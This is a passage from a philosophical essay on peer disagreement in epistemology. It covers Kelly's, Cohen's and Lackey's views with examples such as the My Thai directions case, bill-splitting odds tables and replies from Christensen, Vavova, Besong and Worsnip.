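Cohen fully defends equal weight only for the person who has read the evidence correctly. Suppose again that the data support a credence of 0.2, which is yours, and that your colleague's is 0.8. Cohen holds that you should move to 0.5. But your colleague has data that support 0.2 and a peer whose credence is 0.2, so it seems she should move all the way to 0.2. If you both respond as you should, she ends up at the credence the data support, and you end up at 0.5. Cohen explains this by saying that her opinion misled you, while yours didn't mislead her. The result is still odd, since Kelly would say that the two of you now have exactly the same evidence.

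According to Cohen, Christensen would avoid the problem by limiting the equal weight view to how you should take account of a peer's disagreement, and he thinks no such principle could correct every earlier mistake. Cohen answers that Kelly's principle does correct them, because it requires your colleague to adopt whatever credence her total evidence supports. If the equal weight view doesn't settle what she should believe, it is incomplete.

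Cohen then tentatively suggests how 0.5 might be reasonable for her after all. She knows that she usually reasons well, which gives her some reason to think that she did so this time, though she had no need to consider this until you disagreed. This suggestion risks implying that people who know they reason well can never have an unreasonable opinion, so Cohen distinguishes subtle mistakes from obvious ones. Suppose that van Inwagen's argument against the compatibility of free will and determinism contains a subtle flaw, which David Lewis discovered. Before hearing from Lewis, van Inwagen could reasonably have relied on his general competence, but this defense isn't available to someone who sees one blond person commit a crime and decides that all blond people are criminals. So Cohen lets the quality of the original reasoning affect what is reasonable after a disagreement, at least when the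 reasoning is bad enough.

Cohen calls his view "almost" equal weight for a different reason, which is Lackey's point that you usually know more about your own condition than about a peer's.

### Advice for someone who might be either reader

If you and your colleague both try to follow your total evidence, you will each think that it favours your own reading. In the weighting illustration with w at 0.7, the reasonable credence for both of you is 0.38. If she wrongly thinks she is the better reader, she will get 0.62 and believe that she has followed the same advice. If you split the difference instead, you can at least both work out what your credence should be.

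Kelly agrees that you get no signal telling you whether you have responded correctly to the evidence. But he denies that this makes him an externalist, someone who thinks that justification can depend on facts the believer has no access to. On his view, your evidence includes only considerations you are aware of. You may be unable to tell that you have misjudged them, but he doubts that any plausible theory of justification guarantees that careful reflection will reveal such errors.

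He also considers what happens if your colleague asks why you no longer regard her as a peer. You cite a dispute in which, as you see it, the evidence supported your view and not hers. She won't be impressed, because she thinks the evidence supported hers. Kelly thinks the dispute can still be evidence, even though offering it to her as evidence would be pointless. Following Timothy Williamson, he points out that a sceptic might refuse to accept anything as evidence for anything else, and that you don't lose all your evidence when you meet such a person. He admits that the opposing idea has some appeal, which a fuller defence of his view would have to explain.

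These are good replies to someone who thinks you must be able to prove you are right before you can be justified. They don't help a forecaster who accepts them and wants to know what to do when she might be the one who misread the evidence or the one who read it correctly. Kelly could say that he is describing what makes a belief reasonable, not offering a procedure. Feldman (2009), in *Evidentialism, higher-order evidence, and disagreement*, argues that the only true general principle about how to respond to disagreement is that you should believe what your evidence supports. You can also misapply the equal weight view, because you can be wrong about who your peers are, but once you have identified them it is much easier to follow than Kelly's view.

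Kelly finds it hard to apply his view to arithmetic. He wants the friends with running totals of 5,863 and 5,883 to split the difference, since neither remembers the numbers. So recognizing that each step was correct as you took it gives you no advantage once you can't retrace the steps. He also says that if both still had the list, the one who added correctly could be fairly confident. This is more puzzling, because it is hard to say what extra evidence she would have. Both could see the list, and the numbers on it guarantee the correct total whether or not anyone works it out.

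### Is a peer's opinion evidence about the weather?

Philosophers in this debate mostly treat a colleague's forecast as evidence about how well you have read the data. Chen and Worsnip, in a chapter for *The Routledge Handbook of the Philosophy of Disagreement*, argue that the forecast is also ordinary first-order evidence about the weather. If a reliable forecaster expects rain, that is some evidence of rain, whether or not you have an opinion of your own.

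They point out that the higher-order argument assumes that uniqueness is true, that you and your colleague have the same evidence, and that she is no more likely than you to be irrational. If all this holds, there is at least a 50 percent chance that you have misread the data. But even if you have, it doesn't follow that your forecast is false, since people can overestimate the evidence for true claims as well as false ones. Learning that you may have misread the data is like learning that a red light is shining on a wall that looks red. You lose a reason to think the wall is red, but you don't gain a reason to think it is some other colour. Your colleague's testimony, however, counts directly against your forecast, whether or not uniqueness is true and even if she isn't quite your peer.

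Chen and Worsnip conclude that conciliating is harder to avoid than many people think. This is a good point about everyday disagreements, in which the other person may well know something you don't. It is a weaker objection to Kelly, because his forecasters know that they have the same data. The value of your colleague's forecast as evidence about the rain depends on how she read those data, so a reason to think that she misread them is also a reason to discount her testimony. And testimony gives you a reason to move towards her view, but not necessarily halfway.

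Justin distinguishes two claims. The first is that you should think a peer's opinion is as likely to be correct as your own. The second is that evidence about your reliability, a kind of higher-order evidence, should change what you believe about the disputed question. He treats several of Kelly's objections, including the complaint that conciliating makes rational belief too easy, as problems with higher-order evidence in general. He thinks that if such evidence should affect our ordinary beliefs, conciliationism probably follows. But Kelly already accepts that it should affect them, and he uses his argument about recognition to challenge the claim that the two opinions are equally likely to be correct. A conciliationist would still have to answer that argument.

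Two people can give their opinions equal weight without averaging them. *A Higher-Order Approach to Disagreement* (2017) proposes a "Variably Equal Weight View", on which both people can end up more confident, or less confident, than either was before. For example, two forecasters who start with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 might both end up above 0.9 or below 0.7. So an objection to simple averaging isn't automatically an objection to equal weight.

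Philosophers still disagree about how higher-order evidence combines with first-order evidence. In *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, Whiting describes a detective whose clues suggest that the butler is innocent, but whose assistant says it would be irrational to believe this. Some philosophers think the detective can rationally believe both that the butler is innocent and that the assistant is right. Others think the assistant's testimony defeats the clues. Still others think the clues outweigh the testimony, and some of them explain this by saying that we always have sufficient grounds for true beliefs about what rationality requires. Whiting questions whether fallible people always have such grounds, and whether the grounds would always outweigh the testimony. Kelly's claim about the upward push is weaker, and so easier to accept, because he says only that good evidence helps to justify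 the belief that it is good. But he doesn't say how to work out the strength of the push in a particular dispute.

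## A neighbour disputes where a familiar restaurant is: Lackey's justificationist view

Kelly thinks that someone who has read the evidence correctly can be better justified than a peer who hasn't, even if neither can tell which of them has read it correctly. Lackey looks for an advantage that you can identify. Her best-known example, Directions, appears in full in Besong, *Disagreeing with Confidence*. You have lived in Chicago for fifteen years, and My Thai on Michigan Avenue is one of your favourite restaurants. Your neighbour Jack moved to the city the same weekend as you, knows it as well as you do and sometimes runs into you at My Thai. Today you tell him you're going there, and he replies that My Thai is on State Street. Until now neither of you had any reason to doubt the other's memory.

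Lackey thinks you can go on believing that the restaurant is on Michigan Avenue. She says the same about another case, which Barker describes in *Disagreement and Deep Disagreement*. At lunch you ask one flatmate, Edwin, to pass the wine to the other, Estelle. Edwin says that Estelle isn't here today, although you can see her at the table.

### Something is wrong with one of you

Lackey's argument starts from how well justified your confidence is. After fifteen years of eating at My Thai, you would be unlikely to get the street wrong unless something were the matter with you. The same is true of Jack. So the disagreement is a sign that something is wrong with one of you, but it doesn't yet indicate which one.

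To favour yourself, you need a symmetry breaker, which is a reason to think that Jack is the one who is mistaken. Without one, Lackey writes in a passage Barker quotes, your resistance would be "little more than dogmatic egotism". She finds the symmetry breaker in personal information, which is what you know about your own state but know less well about the other person's. You may know that you are not exhausted, depressed or suffering side effects from medication, but you can't be as sure of this about Jack. The best explanation of the disagreement is therefore that something is wrong with him.

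You may then stop treating Jack as a peer on this question. His opinion would otherwise be a reason to doubt yours, but your personal information removes that reason. But if you remembered that you had started a new medicine this morning, you would have to reconsider.

Personal information helps you rule out only faults that you would probably notice in yourself. Barker points out that if you knew the address only from Google Maps, being sober and well rested wouldn't show that the map was right, however confident you had been in it.

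Lackey sides with the conciliationists about the original restaurant bill case because even a sober, alert person can easily make a mistake when adding in her head, and feeling fine doesn't rule that out. In general, the less justified confidence you have in a belief, the more you must revise it. According to Besong, Lackey suggests that moderately high justified confidence may call for a small revision, but she doesn't say how to distinguish it from very high justified confidence.

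Lackey also uses a loose definition of a peer. Carlson (2020), in *Political Justificationism*, cites a strict definition from her work that requires peers to be equally competent, intelligent and fair-minded, and equally familiar with the evidence and arguments. But Besong explains that she cares about ordinary disagreements between people who would have regarded each other as roughly peers before they disagreed. If peers had to match in everything relevant, Lackey says, they would be more like "epistemic clones". Her own argument also depends on the looser definition, because if you and Jack had to know exactly the same things, you couldn't know more about your own state than about his.

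### Why both conditions matter

An invented example makes the argument easier to assess. You and a friend have each calculated your shares of a bill several times, on paper and with a calculator, and you announce different answers. After so much checking, each of you has a 0.0001 chance of an honest slip. The chance that your friend is joking or impaired is 0.001, but you know enough about yourself to put your own chance at 0.00001. Ignoring the tiny chance that you are both wrong:

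odds that your friend is wrong = (0.0001 + 0.001) / (0.0001 + 0.00001) = 10 to 1

The next table varies the two conditions. The waiter knows nothing special about either of you, so he gives each of you a 0.001 chance of joking or being impaired.

| Situation | Chance your friend is wrong | Chance you are wrong | Odds that your friend is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful checking, as you see it | 0.0011 | 0.00011 | 10 to 1 |
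| Careful checking, as the waiter sees it | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 1 to 1 |
| Less careful checking (slips at 0.001) | 0.002 | 0.00101 | about 2 to 1 |
| Quick mental arithmetic (slips at 0.05) | 0.051 | 0.05001 | about 1.02 to 1 |

Careful checking alone doesn't favour either of you, since the waiter knows about it and still thinks you are equally likely to be right. If you both did the sum quickly, personal information gives you almost no advantage, because an ordinary slip is by far the most likely explanation. You get a substantial advantage only when slips are rare and you know more about yourself than about your friend.

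However, odds of 10 to 1 in your favour don't let you keep all your confidence. Before your friend spoke, you had about one chance in 9,000 of being wrong, and now you have one in eleven. Lackey says that in the best cases you may keep your belief with the same credence, which is too generous on these numbers, although you would lose much less confidence if your friend were a habitual joker.

### One against many, and many against one

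Lackey (2010), in *What should we do when we disagree?*, also argues from the number of people on each side. She argues that the steadfast view faces what she calls the One against Many problem, because if one peer's dissent counts for nothing, it is hard to see why the dissent of many should count. Kelly makes much the same point with the mathematician's rejected proof.

Lackey's objection to the conciliationists is the Many against One problem. Suppose many peers agree with you and one doesn't. If dissent from a peer always requires a substantial revision of your belief, the lone dissenter seems to have too much influence. She answers both problems by making the revision depend on how much justified confidence you already have. Agreement from many peers presumably adds to that confidence, so one dissenter matters less.

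The second problem is serious only for a conciliationist who counts the dissenter's opinion and ignores everyone else's. If ten people, including you, have a credence of 0.9 and one has a credence of 0.1, the average is still about 0.83.

The first problem is harder, and Lackey's view needs to avoid it too. If you may demote Jack because something is probably wrong with him, it is unclear why you may not also demote the next neighbour who says State Street, and the one after that. One possible reply uses the odds. Suppose a second friend checks the bill just as carefully and independently gets the same answer as the first. The chance that both are wrong is at most 0.0011 × 0.0011, or about one in a million, while the chance that you are wrong is still 0.00011. The odds are now at least 90 to 1 against you.

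That assumes your friends' lapses are independent. If there is a 0.0005 chance that they have agreed to tease you, the odds favour you again, by between 4 and 5 to 1. When two people at the same table insist on something absurd, a shared joke may be a better explanation than two separate lapses.

### Can a conciliationist say the same?

Lackey thinks cases of very high justified confidence show that conciliationists should give up the independence principle. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), Christensen accepts much of her analysis but argues that such cases are compatible with the principle.

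In his version, you do the sum on paper, check it, repeat it in several ways on a reliable calculator and keep getting $43. Your friend has been writing and pressing buttons too, and she assures you she was just as careful, but she says $45. Two people who use such reliable methods will almost never sincerely announce different answers, so one of you probably didn't use the method or isn't being sincere. You can largely rule this out for yourself, but not for her. She might be drunk and only going through the motions, lying for a psychology experiment or, as Christensen suggests, doing performance art.

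As with the $450 bill, Christensen thinks you are relying on a fact about your method, not on its result. You could have reasoned this way before the bill arrived. Barker likewise says that Lackey's argument gets around the independence principle without violating it.

Christensen also accepts that personal information makes a tiny difference in quick mental arithmetic, so even there, strictly speaking, you shouldn't split the difference exactly.

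He applies the same kind of asymmetry to a series of disputes. Your almanac is right 98 percent of the time, as are 99 in every 100 others. The remaining one is right only 1 percent of the time, and you are very sure that yours isn't one of those. If a stranger's almanac contradicts yours on a yes-or-no question, your confidence in your almanac's answer should fall from 0.98 to about 0.6. If it contradicts yours on seventeen unrelated questions in a row, it is almost certainly one of the bad ones, and you can trust your own again. This is compatible with Elga's track-record argument, on which it is absurd to conclude that you are the better judge just by comparing verdicts, because you also have a prior reason to trust your almanac.

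If Christensen is right, Lackey's view is less distinctive than it first appears. They agree that you may stand firm over the carefully checked bill and should give way over the quick sum. They still differ over which facts may lower your opinion of the other person. According to Besong, Lackey allows facts that emerge during the dispute, even if they depend on the disputed claims, and Christensen doesn't. But Lackey also requires a symmetry breaker, and the personal information in her standard examples is one that Christensen can accept. It is hard to think of a case in which she needs to rely on facts that he rules out and her verdict is still clearly right.

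### Jack can reason the same way

Jack has fifteen years of experience too. He knows that he is sober, and he knows less about your state. Under Lackey's two conditions, he may conclude that something is wrong with you. Each of you can therefore reasonably keep your own belief, although you can't both be right.

This isn't contradictory, because each of you has evidence that the other lacks. Still, you both know that the other has it. If Jack tells you that he slept well and has drunk nothing, he has shared part of his personal information, and the gap between you should shrink. How much of it remains depends on which fault might explain the disagreement. Nobody else can know in the way you do that you aren't joking, but people don't always notice when their own memory is failing. Your advantage is therefore smaller in Directions than it would be if a joke were the main alternative.

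The argument also doesn't cover many of the disputes that people worry about. Barker thinks we can easily make mistakes about politics, philosophy, the time a film starts or the street a new restaurant is on, even when our minds are working normally. Lackey's view requires conciliation in all these cases, so it has nearly the same sceptical consequences as the conciliationism it was supposed to improve on.

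### Is confidence the right thing to measure?

Vavova (2013), in *Confidence, Evidence, and Disagreement*, argues that no simple rule connects justified confidence with how much you should revise your belief. In one of her examples, you and your friend are both very good at percentages and rarely make a mistake about a bill. You say $43 and she says $44. Although you began with high justified confidence, you should become less sure, because her answer gives you no reason to think that she is joking or drunk.

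The odds help to explain this. Suppose you each slip only once in 200 bills. That justifies considerable confidence, but you are still five times as likely to slip as your friend is to be joking or impaired, so the odds that she is wrong are only about 1.2 to 1. High confidence lets you keep your view despite the disagreement only when it comes from a method so reliable that slips are rarer than jokes or impairment.

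In Vavova's opposite case, you are bad at percentages and panic about tipping too little. You say $43, and your friend says $385. You had little justified confidence in $43, but her answer hardly affects it, because she is more likely to be joking or drunk than to be right. Lackey can reply that you may be unsure of $43 and still be very sure that nobody owes hundreds of dollars, since she allows a well-justified belief to protect a weaker one. Vavova expects this reply, but thinks a rule with enough such additions to be true would be too complicated to be useful, and that what matters is why you are sure.

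She also thinks that low confidence can make disagreement matter less. If the evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime is hard to interpret, you should expect many informed people to disagree with you, and you should already have lowered your confidence. You then learn little from meeting one of them. This is a good objection to the claim that you should always revise more when your confidence is less justified, though it only applies to people who had already lowered their confidence.

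### The bird and the hologram

Besong's objection concerns what happens when the other person explains herself, and it starts from another of Lackey's cases. You and your friend Eva are looking out of a library window. You glimpse a bird and hastily conclude that it was a magpie. Eva says that nothing flew by. Lackey thinks you can't be highly justified in believing that it was a magpie, or even a bird, but that you can be highly justified in believing that something flew by. You may therefore keep that belief and conclude that something is wrong with Eva.

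In Besong's continuation of the story, Eva isn't surprised that you saw something. She says that engineering students have been testing holograms around the campus, including one of a bird, and that the holograms are visible only from certain angles. Last week she saw a dog among the bookcases that her friend couldn't see, and her friend told her about the project. She thinks you should suspend judgement about whether anything flew by.

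That seems right, and it would be dogmatic to ignore her. But you started with high justified confidence and still know more about your own state than about hers, so if those two conditions are always enough, you may keep your belief. And if you have already decided that something is wrong with Eva, you have a reason to distrust her story about the holograms too.

Lackey could reply that her argument assumed the disagreement was a sign that something was wrong with one of you, whereas the holograms would explain it even if you are both well. She also says that new evidence can undo the protection that personal information gives. Demoting Eva needn't mean ignoring everything she says, especially if you can ask one of the students. But it is hard to say when an explanation like Eva's is good enough, since she may be joking about the holograms too.

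Besong considers amending the rule so that you could keep your belief unless the other person offers evidence that would undermine it if true. This gives the right answer about the holograms but not about careful checking. Suppose you and Joe both use calculators, and you get $12 each while he gets $15. Joe says that he did the sum correctly. If that is true, you are wrong, so under the amended rule you must suspend judgement, though Lackey says you needn't.

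### Two weaker proposals

Besong argues that these difficulties leave Lackey with a dilemma. If high justified confidence and personal information are always enough, her view is too dogmatic. If they are only sometimes enough, she must say what else is needed. Besong thinks Lackey's clearest statements support the stronger version, though he acknowledges some signs of the weaker one.

He finds the weaker version in the work of Michael Bergmann. Bergmann holds that learning that someone disagrees with you defeats your belief if you seriously doubt, or should seriously doubt, that you are the more trustworthy one on this occasion. Otherwise you may keep it. This principle lets you take Eva's holograms seriously, because they should make you doubt that you are more trustworthy than she is about what was outside. But the principle doesn't specify when you should have such doubts, and Bergmann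 thinks there are few uncontroversial answers.

Besong looks for a way to complete the principle. It might require you to have a justified belief that the other person's confidence is less well supported than yours. It can't be enough that she still seems mistaken to you, since she would seem that way to any dogmatist. But if you can use your original reasoning to justify this belief, you can demote almost anyone, and if you can't, you may no longer be justified in standing firm about My Thai. Carlson also finds "it depends" unsatisfying until someone says what it depends on. For political disputes, he proposes looking at the subject, how widely the two sides disagree, where their opinions came from and what is at stake.

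Comparing the odds of each explanation partly completes Bergmann's principle. In Eva's case, you would have to estimate how likely she is to be impaired or joking, and how likely students are to be projecting birds outside the library. Besong would reply that these estimates require the same judgements the principle was supposed to guide. That is true, but making them at least shows which facts would settle the matter.

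Worsnip (2014), in *Disagreement about Disagreement?*, proposes that how much you should conciliate depends on how firmly you have established each person's reliability. You might estimate that you and a friend are each right about 95 percent of bills, but base your own figure on a thousand checked sums and hers on twenty. Your estimate of your own reliability is then more resilient, meaning that new evidence would change it less. Worsnip calls the difference in resilience between the two estimates "net resilience". The larger it is in your favour, the less you need to conciliate.

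Christensen says something similar about a stranger in a foil hat who tells you that nearly everyone is deluded and that he learned this from Elvis, whose face appeared in his waffle. The stranger disputes so many of your beliefs that you have little independent basis for judging him. Christensen thinks you must revise your beliefs only to the extent that you have strong independent reasons to regard him as your equal, and you have almost none here.

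Resilience perhaps should not matter much in a single dispute with someone you consider equally reliable. If you estimate that you and your friend each get 95 percent of bills right, the two of you are equally likely to have made today's mistake, whether the estimate rests on twenty sums or a thousand. Resilience matters more afterwards, because one mistake changes a short record more than a long one.

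Worsnip's proposal also gives a different reason for taking Jack seriously. You have known him for fifteen years, so you have plenty of evidence about how good his memory is. A stranger at the bus stop might seem just as likely to know where My Thai is, but you would have much less evidence for that judgment. Other things being equal, you should revise your belief more when Jack disagrees with you than when the stranger does, even if you know no more about how Jack is feeling today than about how the stranger is.
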